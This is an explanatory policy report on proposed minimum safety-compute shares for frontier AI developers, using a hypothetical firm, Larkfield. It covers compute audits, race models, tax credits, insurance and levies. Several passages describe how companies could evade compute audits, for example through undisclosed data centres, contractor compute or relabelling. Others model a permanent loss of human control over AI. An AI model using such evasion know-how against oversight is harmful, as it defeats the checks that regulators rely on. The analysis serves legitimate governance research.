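Any minimum safety share needs a way to stop companies from relabelling their ordinary work as safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their own projects and most projects probably contain some of each. Under its plan, an auditor would mainly check whether the company had published the work. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

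Suppose Larkfield uses $40 million of its safety compute to develop a training method that cuts its costs by $100 million a year. Once it publishes the method, its rivals can make similar savings, so Larkfield gains no lead over them. But it still saves $100 million a year, which recovers the $40 million within five months. Publication therefore strongly deters companies that want to get ahead, but has less effect on those that want to cut costs. If several developers did this, they would learn from one another's capability research, and the floor could speed up the work it was meant to displace. This risk is one reason to start the floor at 5 per cent.

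Full publication could also make the safety research less useful. If Larkfield had to release all the code behind an experiment, it would avoid running experiments on its best models, since the code might reveal how it builds them. Its researchers would study older or simpler systems and might miss problems that appear only in the newest ones. The group therefore suggests that companies publish all results but be allowed, with prior approval, to withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the companies published any progress on capabilities.

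These exceptions bring back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. When Larkfield asks to withhold ten pages, an auditor has to decide whether they contain an advance in capabilities, though this is still less work than classifying every project in the company. Developers would also need to withhold safety results that could help people do harm, such as a reliable way to make a model explain how to grow a pathogen.

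In an alternative that the group considers about equally good, companies could keep their safety research private. Auditors would check that it really was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The government would then adjust the floor according to that gain. This would protect trade secrets better, but it requires auditors to make the distinction that the group expects regulators to find very difficult.

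### What the shares would mean for Anthropic

According to its share prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Five per cent of that is about $0.45 billion, and 25 per cent is about $2.24 billion. The table compares the full plan with a rough breakdown of Anthropic's spending. The breakdown uses the same estimates as the earlier figure of $356 million for safety, so it shows only the scale.

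| Use of computing | Rough division, first half of 2026 | Under the 70 and 25 per cent minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $3.02 billion (34 per cent) | $6.27 billion |
| Safety research | $0.36 billion (4 per cent) | $2.24 billion |
| Other research, training and internal use | $5.57 billion (62 per cent) | $0.45 billion |

On these numbers, Anthropic would need only about $90 million more in safety computing to reach the starting floor of 5 per cent. It might need more, because unpublished safety research would not count. The full plan would require about six times as much safety computing as in the first column and cut the last category by 92 per cent.

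Anthropic would also have to devote twice as much computing to its customers. If it could not find enough customers at current prices, it could charge less or use more computing to answer each question. It could also own or rent fewer chips. With half as many, it would meet the same percentages with half as much safety research. Korean financial companies could similarly meet their 7 per cent security target by cutting the rest of their IT budgets.

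Fines as small as those in current state laws would not enforce such a floor. A company in this position would save $1.88 billion in six months by leaving its safety computing unchanged, while California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. The American rule for health insurers avoids this problem by making an insurer that falls short pay the whole difference to its customers. An AI law could similarly make a developer give its missing share to outside researchers as computing time. The AI Futures Project's proposal already lets companies meet the minimum with donations, so the law would only have to make the donation compulsory after a shortfall.

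### How an audit of compute would work

Any minimum safety share depends on someone being able to check how a developer uses its compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that developers should begin with regular reports on their compute use, checked by outside auditors. The auditors would have to establish that the computers a company discloses are doing what it claims, and that it has no others. Almost any restriction on AI research depends on these two checks. For example, if a law made Larkfield wait 90 days before using a new model in its research, Larkfield could break the rule by running the model in a data centre that the auditors didn't know about.

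A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure for such reports.

First, the company logs every job on its computers, recording the number and type of chips, how long the job ran and who started it. For a research job, the log also contains the code, the data and links to any further jobs or AI agents that the job launched. For a customer's request, the log also contains the customer's account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later uses the exchange for training. It includes the text itself unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it. In that case, an auditor has less evidence that the request came from a customer's business.

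Second, the company classifies the jobs, using both AI and people. A job counts as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers experimenting with better algorithms, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models inside the company to support any of these. Anthropic's own count treats mixed work similarly.

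The company also has to convert different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose Larkfield's safety and capability researchers each use 100,000 hours of chip time, but the capability researchers have newer chips that do three times as much work per hour. Without the conversion, safety would appear to receive half of the total. Measured in hours on the older chip, safety receives 100,000 out of 400,000, or 25 per cent. The company then estimates how much of its equipment stood idle because it was broken, held in reserve or not yet in service. An auditor has to check this category too, since a company could list chips as idle while using them for secret experiments.

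Third, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives the division of compute, the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not classify as capability work, with larger projects proportionally more likely to be selected.

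The sample gives outsiders a real chance of noticing a large deception. If a tenth of the compute in this category went to mislabelled capability work, the probability that none of the 30 sampled projects would be mislabelled is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If only a hundredth did, the probability is 74 per cent. Even when the sample includes a mislabelled project, readers must be able to recognise it as capability work from its description.

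Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report.

The procedure would produce a breakdown like the one below. Both columns are illustrative, and the second comes from the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Use of compute | No restriction | With less capability work |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |
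| Programs that screen for misuse | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Capability research | 64 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Other research | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Idle | 7 per cent | 7 per cent |

A law with a safety floor would have to specify which rows count towards it. In the first column, the company falls short of a 5 per cent floor if only "other research" counts. If programs that screen for misuse also count, it reaches 8 per cent and complies without changing anything. "Other research" could also include work that isn't safety research, such as a study of how AI affects wages.

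### Loopholes and the 6 per cent error

Dean and Larsen list at least seven ways to attack the procedure. They worry particularly about two that don't require anyone to lie outright. The first is to use compute that the company's own records don't cover. If Larkfield pays a contractor to run experiments in the contractor's data centre, Larkfield's logs can be accurate and still omit the work. The second is to misclassify capability work as safety work. A manager who wants a project to count as safety can convince herself that it does, especially when it has elements of both. The company should therefore state in each report that it has done neither, so that it cannot later claim to have overlooked the issue.

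Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might hide work from the executives. A legal penalty for false reports would give the chief executive and the board a strong reason to look for mistakes themselves. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies begin by including the reports in their safety frameworks under SB 53. California's Attorney General could then sue a large developer that broke its promise to report, although not for giving too little compute to safety. Dean and Larsen suggest later moving the reports to a channel with greater liability, such as the companies' financial accounts.

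Larsen and Dean do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have much more to gain by cheating under a binding limit than under a voluntary report. They argue that with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under a binding limit. This is a projection for a system they propose, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

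Whether an error of 6 per cent is small enough depends on the floor and on what the 6 per cent is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of all compute, a reported safety share of 25 per cent could be anything from 19 to 31 per cent. The auditor could still tell this company from one with a share of 4 per cent. But a reported share of 5 per cent could conceal a true share of zero, so the cautious starting floor would be the hardest to enforce by counting chips alone. If the error is instead 6 per cent of the reported figure, a share of 5 per cent means 4.7 to 5.3 per cent, and even a low floor is enforceable. The duty to publish would help in either case, because an auditor could ask to see the research the compute produced.

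The AI Futures Project wants auditors to work inside the company with extensive access, and thinks interviews with employees might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. AI systems could do some of the checking without exposing the company's secrets, because the company can wipe their memory afterwards. Some chips can also provide evidence by certifying which program they ran in a protected area, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data.

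The group expects auditors inside the companies to be enough for a domestic rule. An agreement between countries would need stronger checks, such as devices that record traffic between chips, because a government has more ways than a company to tamper with equipment or hide a data centre. Some of the necessary access already exists. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, although letting evaluators in is easier than accepting a limit they enforce.

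### Caps and conditional incentives

Several related proposals would restrict capability work without reserving anything for safety. Larsen and Dean consider capping capability work at 15 per cent of compute, and *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard limit on the compute companies use for internal research and development. Larkfield could comply with the 15 per cent cap by using 84 per cent of its compute for customers and 1 per cent for safety. Such a cap might still reduce risk by slowing development.

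The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would shift resources only after evidence of danger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government first set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They do not want to create a regulator that someone could easily misuse, and they remain unsure whether pacing research would do more good than harm. Their approach avoids imposing costs for a danger that may never arise, but unlike a permanent floor on safety spending, it depends on officials noticing in time that a company has passed the threshold.

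Amodei also favours limits on what models can do over caps on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set the limits he proposes. He would exempt safety work from his proposed waiting period for new models, so someone would still have to decide which uses of a model qualify. Anthropic has voluntarily moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and plans to add more than 100 people, but it could reverse this shift.

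### Who could impose a floor

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already, with little preparation, make companies slow down. It acknowledges that some of its proposals might need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency that can compel audits might require a new statute. This is the view of a policy design group, and a court could disagree.

None of the American laws described so far expressly lets an official set a minimum share for safety. SB 53 and SB 315 make large developers follow their own frameworks. New York's DIGIT might be able to use its power over reporting to require companies to state how they divide their compute. An order to change that division would be much harder to justify under a transparency law.

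Export controls gave the Commerce Department enough power to keep Fable 5 off the market in June. The department might try to make a licence conditional on safety research, but it would have to explain how a fixed share of a company's computing relates to an export. A developer required to publish code could argue that the government was taking its trade secrets without compensation.

The European Commission can order a provider to reduce a particular risk, which can cost the provider money. But requiring every provider to spend a fixed share on safety would be a new duty, so the Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the AI Act. China has the closest existing model, since its ministries already set safety funds for 12 hazardous industries. But those funds are based on a workplace safety law, which officials would have to extend to cover the danger that a chatbot helps someone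 build a weapon.

The main federal proposals would not fill the gap, since published accounts of them mention no spending minimum. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi, who had not yet studied the whole text, describes the FRONTIER Act as largely a federal version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act and notes that it doesn't require developers to keep catastrophic risk below any level. He says it includes an emergency shutdown power, which other accounts do not mention, and a licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending. These accounts cover only prominent American bills, so a bill elsewhere might include a spending minimum.

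A federal minimum safety share would face the same risk of a presidential veto as other AI bills. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" could win majorities large enough to override a veto. He also reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. A law that took control of a quarter of a company's computers would be a much bigger step for legislators than any of those measures, and general support for safety rules doesn't show that voters would back it.

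A state could act sooner, because no federal statute yet displaces state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing certain new duties. A spending floor is not among them, but a state would struggle to enforce one if it could not require an audit or a report.

### A tax credit instead

In 2025 the advocacy group ARI proposed a tax credit to encourage voluntary spending on AI safety. Axios reported that the group wanted Republicans to include a 25 per cent credit for research on AI security and responsible development in that year's budget package. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings. The research could cover bias, attacks by adversaries, data privacy and transparency. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme and could consult technical and consumer agencies.

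A credit lowers the price of safety research. If Larkfield spends an extra $40 million and receives $10 million back, taxpayers cover a quarter of the cost. A company that spends nothing forgoes the credit but breaks no law. A spending floor instead requires the company to pay for safety research itself.

The effect of the credit would depend on whether it applied to all qualifying research or only to the increase. Suppose Larkfield spent $100 million last year and spends $101 million this year. If the credit applies to all of it, Larkfield receives $25.25 million for adding $1 million. If the credit applies only to the increase, it receives $250,000, which might not persuade a company that had other uses for the money. Either version could encourage Larkfield to spread an increase over several years, because a jump to $200 million in one year would raise the amount it had to beat in the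 next.

The tax authorities would face the same relabelling problem as compute auditors. ARI's condition that companies publish their findings would discourage relabelling somewhat, as publication would under the AI Futures Project's plan. Axios judged in 2025 that lawmakers would probably prefer financial incentives to new rules, because Republicans had almost no interest in regulating the industry.

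## Whether a spending floor would reduce risk

Spending floors and tax credits for safety research both rest on the assumption that developers left to themselves spend too little on it. Economists have a standard reason to expect this, which is that a company bears the whole cost of its research but gets only part of the benefit. If Larkfield finds a way to stop models from deceiving their testers and publishes it, its rivals' models become safer too, and so people who have never bought anything from Larkfield also benefit.

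### Two companies and one disaster

Suppose Larkfield has one equally large rival, Marram. A disaster involving either company's model would cost each company $6 billion and the public $88 billion, or $100 billion in total. A safety project costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. This reduction is worth $1 billion to everyone together but only $60 million to Larkfield, which would lose $40 million by paying for the project alone.

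Competition adds a second problem. Larkfield could instead spend the $100 million on capability research and raise its chance of winning a $5 billion market by four percentage points. That increase is worth $200 million to Larkfield and costs Marram the same amount. Marram has the same choice. The table shows what each company gains or loses, leaving out the $100 million that each spends either way.

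| | Marram funds safety | Marram funds capability |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield funds safety | Each gains $120 million | Larkfield loses $140 million, Marram gains $260 million |
| Larkfield funds capability | Larkfield gains $260 million, Marram loses $140 million | Neither gains anything |

Larkfield and Marram each do better by funding capability, whatever the other does. Both therefore fund capability, their efforts cancel out, and the chance of a disaster stays the same. If a spending floor made both fund safety, each company would gain $120 million and the public would gain $1.76 billion. Each company could sensibly support such a law while refusing to fund safety alone.

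The case for a spending floor is weaker for safety work that helps sell a product. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that few people would buy a self-driving car unless it was both safe and capable. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces already encourage companies to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers. Companies should therefore underinvest most in preventing catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders.

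### What race models add

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that cutting safety to move faster improves a company's expected place in the AI race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut safety too. They can keep cutting until winning is barely worth the risk. In an early model of such a race, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, companies cut safety even though they all get nothing if disaster strikes, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. The argument assumes that safety work speeds up development less than other investments do.

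In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), companies divide their resources once between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports their finding that splitting the industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed. In a model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because its rivals cannot keep up and it no longer needs to hurry. But a modest subsidy to a slightly more careful developer can backfire if its rival cuts corners to catch up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for selected values but did not prove them in general.

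In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether two profit-seeking companies could slow down without government help. When the two are level, both can pause as long as their AI models are not too far beyond what safety methods can handle. If the models are further ahead than that, both race. In one version of the paper's model, a race remains possible even if safety methods improve almost as fast as companies can develop AI. More safety research may therefore reduce the danger of a race without eliminating that danger.

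### How safety compute lowers risk in Gan's model

None of these models tests a minimum share of compute over time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, comes closer. It models one developer that obeys a regulator, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Without new rules, this period lasts 18 months. At the start, the developer gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

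The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the rate per month at which it occurs, has two sources: running the current model and training a more capable one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

hazard = (risk of running the model + risk per advance × pace of advance) × e^(−S)

Spending 5 per cent of compute on safety research for a year adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the later hazard by 0.36. A hazard of 3 per cent a month would fall to about 1.1 per cent. Knowledge lowers the hazard in every month after it is gained, so knowledge gained in the last week has almost no effect.

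Gan then lets the regulator move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Capability research's share stays at 50 per cent in every row of the table.

| Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent throughout | 75 per cent |
| 14.8 per cent throughout | 58 per cent |
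| 25.8 per cent at first, then 5 per cent | 52 per cent |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5 per cent | 51 per cent |

If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the rule in the last row lowers it to 14 per cent. Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three rules, so the gain from the second row to the fourth comes entirely from better timing. Customers lose little when compute goes to safety early, because the developer then has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

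These percentages follow from assumed inputs and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25 per cent is Gan's own lower alternative. Gan also assumes that safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause to cut the chance from 75 to 40 per cent. The model is therefore useful for comparing ways to schedule and pay for safety research, but it is not evidence that such research works.

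A floor that stays constant, or starts low and rises, would miss part of the gain from early spending. The AI Futures Project's proposed floor would rise but reach its full level by roughly the time Gan's 18 months begin. The two schedules are compatible if the share rises until then and falls afterward.

### Whose compute should go to safety

The extra safety compute can come from serving customers or from capability research. If Larkfield has 100,000 chips and moves 1,000 from serving customers to safety, customers lose some service now, but better models arrive on time. If the chips come from capability research, customers keep their service, but the final model arrives about three days later. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs the use of models that are already dangerous.

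Whether it is better to take chips for safety research from customers alone or from capability research as well depends largely on how many of the capability researchers' chips customers can use once the final model is finished. If customers can use nearly all of them immediately, they lose a lot from each day of delay, so it is better to take the safety chips from customers now. If customers can't use most of them, they lose little from a delay, and capability research should contribute too. In Gan's baseline, customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute at the end.

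If more than 64 per cent of a developer's compute goes to capability research, the developer should take some of the extra safety compute from that research, no matter how much compute customers can use. Based on Anthropic's share prospectus, Gan calculates that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could still be below 64 per cent, but it suggests that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. A larger safety requirement also favours taking compute from capability research, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

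Gan limits what customers may lose but does not address how much society should spend in total. Charles Jones does so in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In the example of Larkfield and Marram, society should keep funding $100 million projects until the next one would lower the chance of a disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because lowering the chance of a $100 billion loss by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 million. The right total therefore depends on the possible harm and on how well the research works. Neither has a fixed relation to a company's research budget, so a floor of 25 per cent or a third of that budget can only be a rough guess at the right amount.

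### When developers respond by racing harder

A developer that competes with others may respond to a spending floor by speeding up. In Gan's paper on races, three labs each choose how much compute to use for capability research. Each gains by finishing first but takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds. When a law requires every lab to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would have fallen further if the labs had not sped up.

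Gan's labs earn nothing from customers during the race, which makes this response more extreme than it would be in reality. Larkfield could not give up all its sales, but it might still move some compute from customers to capability research. The AI Futures Project's plan would prevent this by also reserving 70 per cent of compute for customers.

In this model, limiting capability research directly reduces risk more than a spending floor does. With safety spending still at 5 per cent, a common limit that delays the final model by no more than a year lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 per cent. If the delay can be any length, the best common limit lowers it to 6 per cent, but it almost stops capability research and extends the time to the final model from 18 months to 69. The limit has to cover every lab, because if one lab slows down that much by itself, its rivals slow only a little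 and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent.

These results suggest that a spending floor would be a useful addition to a limit on speed but a poor substitute for one. The size of the effect depends on the assumed danger and value of winning, so the comparison between policies is more informative than any single percentage.

### Objections to a floor

A floor on money or compute measures a developer's effort, which may do little to reduce risk. Gan tests what happens when a developer gives safety a constant 14.5 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 51 to 31 per cent if the research is one and a half times as productive as expected, but only from 98 to 97 per cent if it is a quarter as productive. An inspector would find the developer equally compliant in both cases. The spending minimum for American health insurers has the same weakness. Supporters of a floor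 can reply that an auditor can count chips today, while nobody can reliably measure the risk of catastrophe. That justifies measuring effort for now, especially if companies must also publish what the research finds.

Companies may also relabel ordinary work as safety research. In Gan's formula, half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5 to 25 per cent therefore speeds up learning by 62 per cent. But if half of that 25 per cent is relabelled capability work, the true safety share is 12.5 per cent and learning speeds up by only 29 per cent, so more than half of the benefit is lost. If Larkfield can fill the whole quota by relabelling ordinary work it already does, all of the benefit is lost.

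Genuine safety research can also speed up capabilities. In one test, Gan assumes that each chip used for safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. With the same 14.5 per cent share, this raises the chance of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent, so the floor still reduces risk by nearly as much. The true fraction could be much higher than a fifth for work that also improves the product, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

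Labs would still have a reason to race if a spending floor required them to publish their safety work, because they would keep their main capability research private. Gan shows that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the best common limit, but a floor would require them to publish only part of their work.

There may also be too few good projects and researchers to absorb the money. If Larkfield met a floor by hiring Marram's safety researchers at double their salaries, its spending would rise sharply, but the two companies together would do no more research than before. A floor based on compute would be less affected by higher salaries, but it could lead companies to run large experiments that nobody needs. Raising the floor gradually would give universities time to train people, and Larkfield could donate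 compute to outside researchers who have ideas but no chips. AI agents may also do some of the work, though people would still have to check whether the results were right.

A fixed share may also become unsuitable from one year to the next. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, more safety compute improves a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster, while better performance can worsen them. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them, and the odds start at 4 to 1, a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Larkfield then acquires 16 times as much compute and keeps the same safety share. If performance makes safety only slightly harder (a performance-safety trade-off of 0.5 in the model), the odds improve to 8 to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to 11 per cent. If performance makes safety much harder (a trade-off of 1.5), the odds worsen to 2 to 1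 and the chance rises to 33 per cent. At the growth rate that Gan assumes, compute increases 16-fold in two years, so a legislature would have to review the percentage often.

The same percentage can also suit one company but not another. A developer that builds on older published methods may be able to copy proven safeguards cheaply, while a company at the frontier faces dangers that nobody has studied. China's safety funds charge more for dangerous mines, but regulators have no comparable ranking for AI models. A single percentage for all frontier developers is at least simple, and it gives none of them a reason to argue for a lower rate.

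### A required outcome, insurance or a levy

Governments could pursue the same goal without setting a floor. These are the main differences for Larkfield:

| Rule | What Larkfield must do | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Give safety a set share of its money or compute | Which safety work to do |
| Required outcome | Keep its assessed risk below a limit, even if it has to slow down | How to reduce the risk and what to spend |
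| Liability with compulsory insurance | Pay for the harm it causes and buy cover for it | Whether to add safeguards or pay a higher premium |
| Levy | Pay into a fund for independent research | How much safety work to do itself |

Under a required outcome, Larkfield's obligations depend on its results. The company can stop at a $5 million safeguard if that brings the risk below the limit, but it must slow down or hold the model back if $1 billion of research doesn't. However, the risk is hard to measure. If one assessor estimates a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe a month and another estimates 5 per cent, it is unclear whether the company meets a 1 per cent limit. A monthly limit could also allow a slow developer to take more risk in total than a fast one, because a company that stays exactly at 1 per cent a month has a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months and a 50 per cent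 chance over 69 months.

An outcome rule may also conflict with other promises. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines when a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a finish date for development. If waiting is the only way to keep the risk down, a government cannot also guarantee that its companies will stay ahead of a foreign rival.

Liability gives the company a financial reason to spend on safety. Suppose the risk in the earlier example comes entirely from Larkfield's model, and a court would hold the company liable for all $100 billion of damage. Larkfield would lose everything it owns, say $30 billion. A safety project that lowers the risk by one percentage point is then worth $300 million to Larkfield, more than the $200 million it could gain from capability research. But Larkfield still ignores the other $70 billion of damage because it would be bankrupt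 and unable to pay, which lawyers call being judgment-proof.

Compulsory insurance could close this gap. If Larkfield had to insure the full $100 billion, lowering the risk by one percentage point would cut a fair premium by $1 billion, ten times the cost of the project. The insurer would also have reason to inspect Larkfield, require safeguards and refuse cover if the company ignored them. This works only if the insurer can judge the risk. If the premium stays the same whatever Larkfield does, insurance makes the company less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage.

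Trout finds that some insurers have funded safety research and enforced safety codes, while others have underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. For frontier AI, Trout recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few large developers. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but it did not fund the research.

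A mutual would also address part of the underinvestment problem. In the original example, the $100 million safety project saves Larkfield and Marram $60 million each. Neither would pay for it alone, but a mutual that covered both companies' losses would save $120 million and could fund it. The public's $880 million would count toward the mutual's savings only if the law made developers liable for harm to outsiders. If humans permanently lost control of AI, there might be no court to award damages or insurer to pay them.

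A levy addresses the shared benefits of research more directly. If Larkfield had to pay 5 per cent of its $2 billion research budget into a public fund, independent scientists would receive $100 million a year and publish results that every developer could use. Larkfield could not keep the money by relabelling its own projects as safety research. But the scientists would need access to its newest models to study the latest dangers, and Larkfield would not have to adopt the safeguards they found. In Gan's race model, making safety research a quarter more productive for everyone would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old pace. Because they speed up in response, it falls only to 66 per cent.

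The effect of a levy also depends on what it taxes. According to Gan, Jones ends his 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would also make computing more expensive, and Jensen and colleagues find that this can raise or lower risk because developers cut both performance and safety research. When better performance makes safety much harder, the cut in performance lowers risk by more than the lost safety research raises it. When performance and safety conflict less, the lost research has the larger effect and risk rises. A levy on revenue would fund the same research without changing the price of chips.
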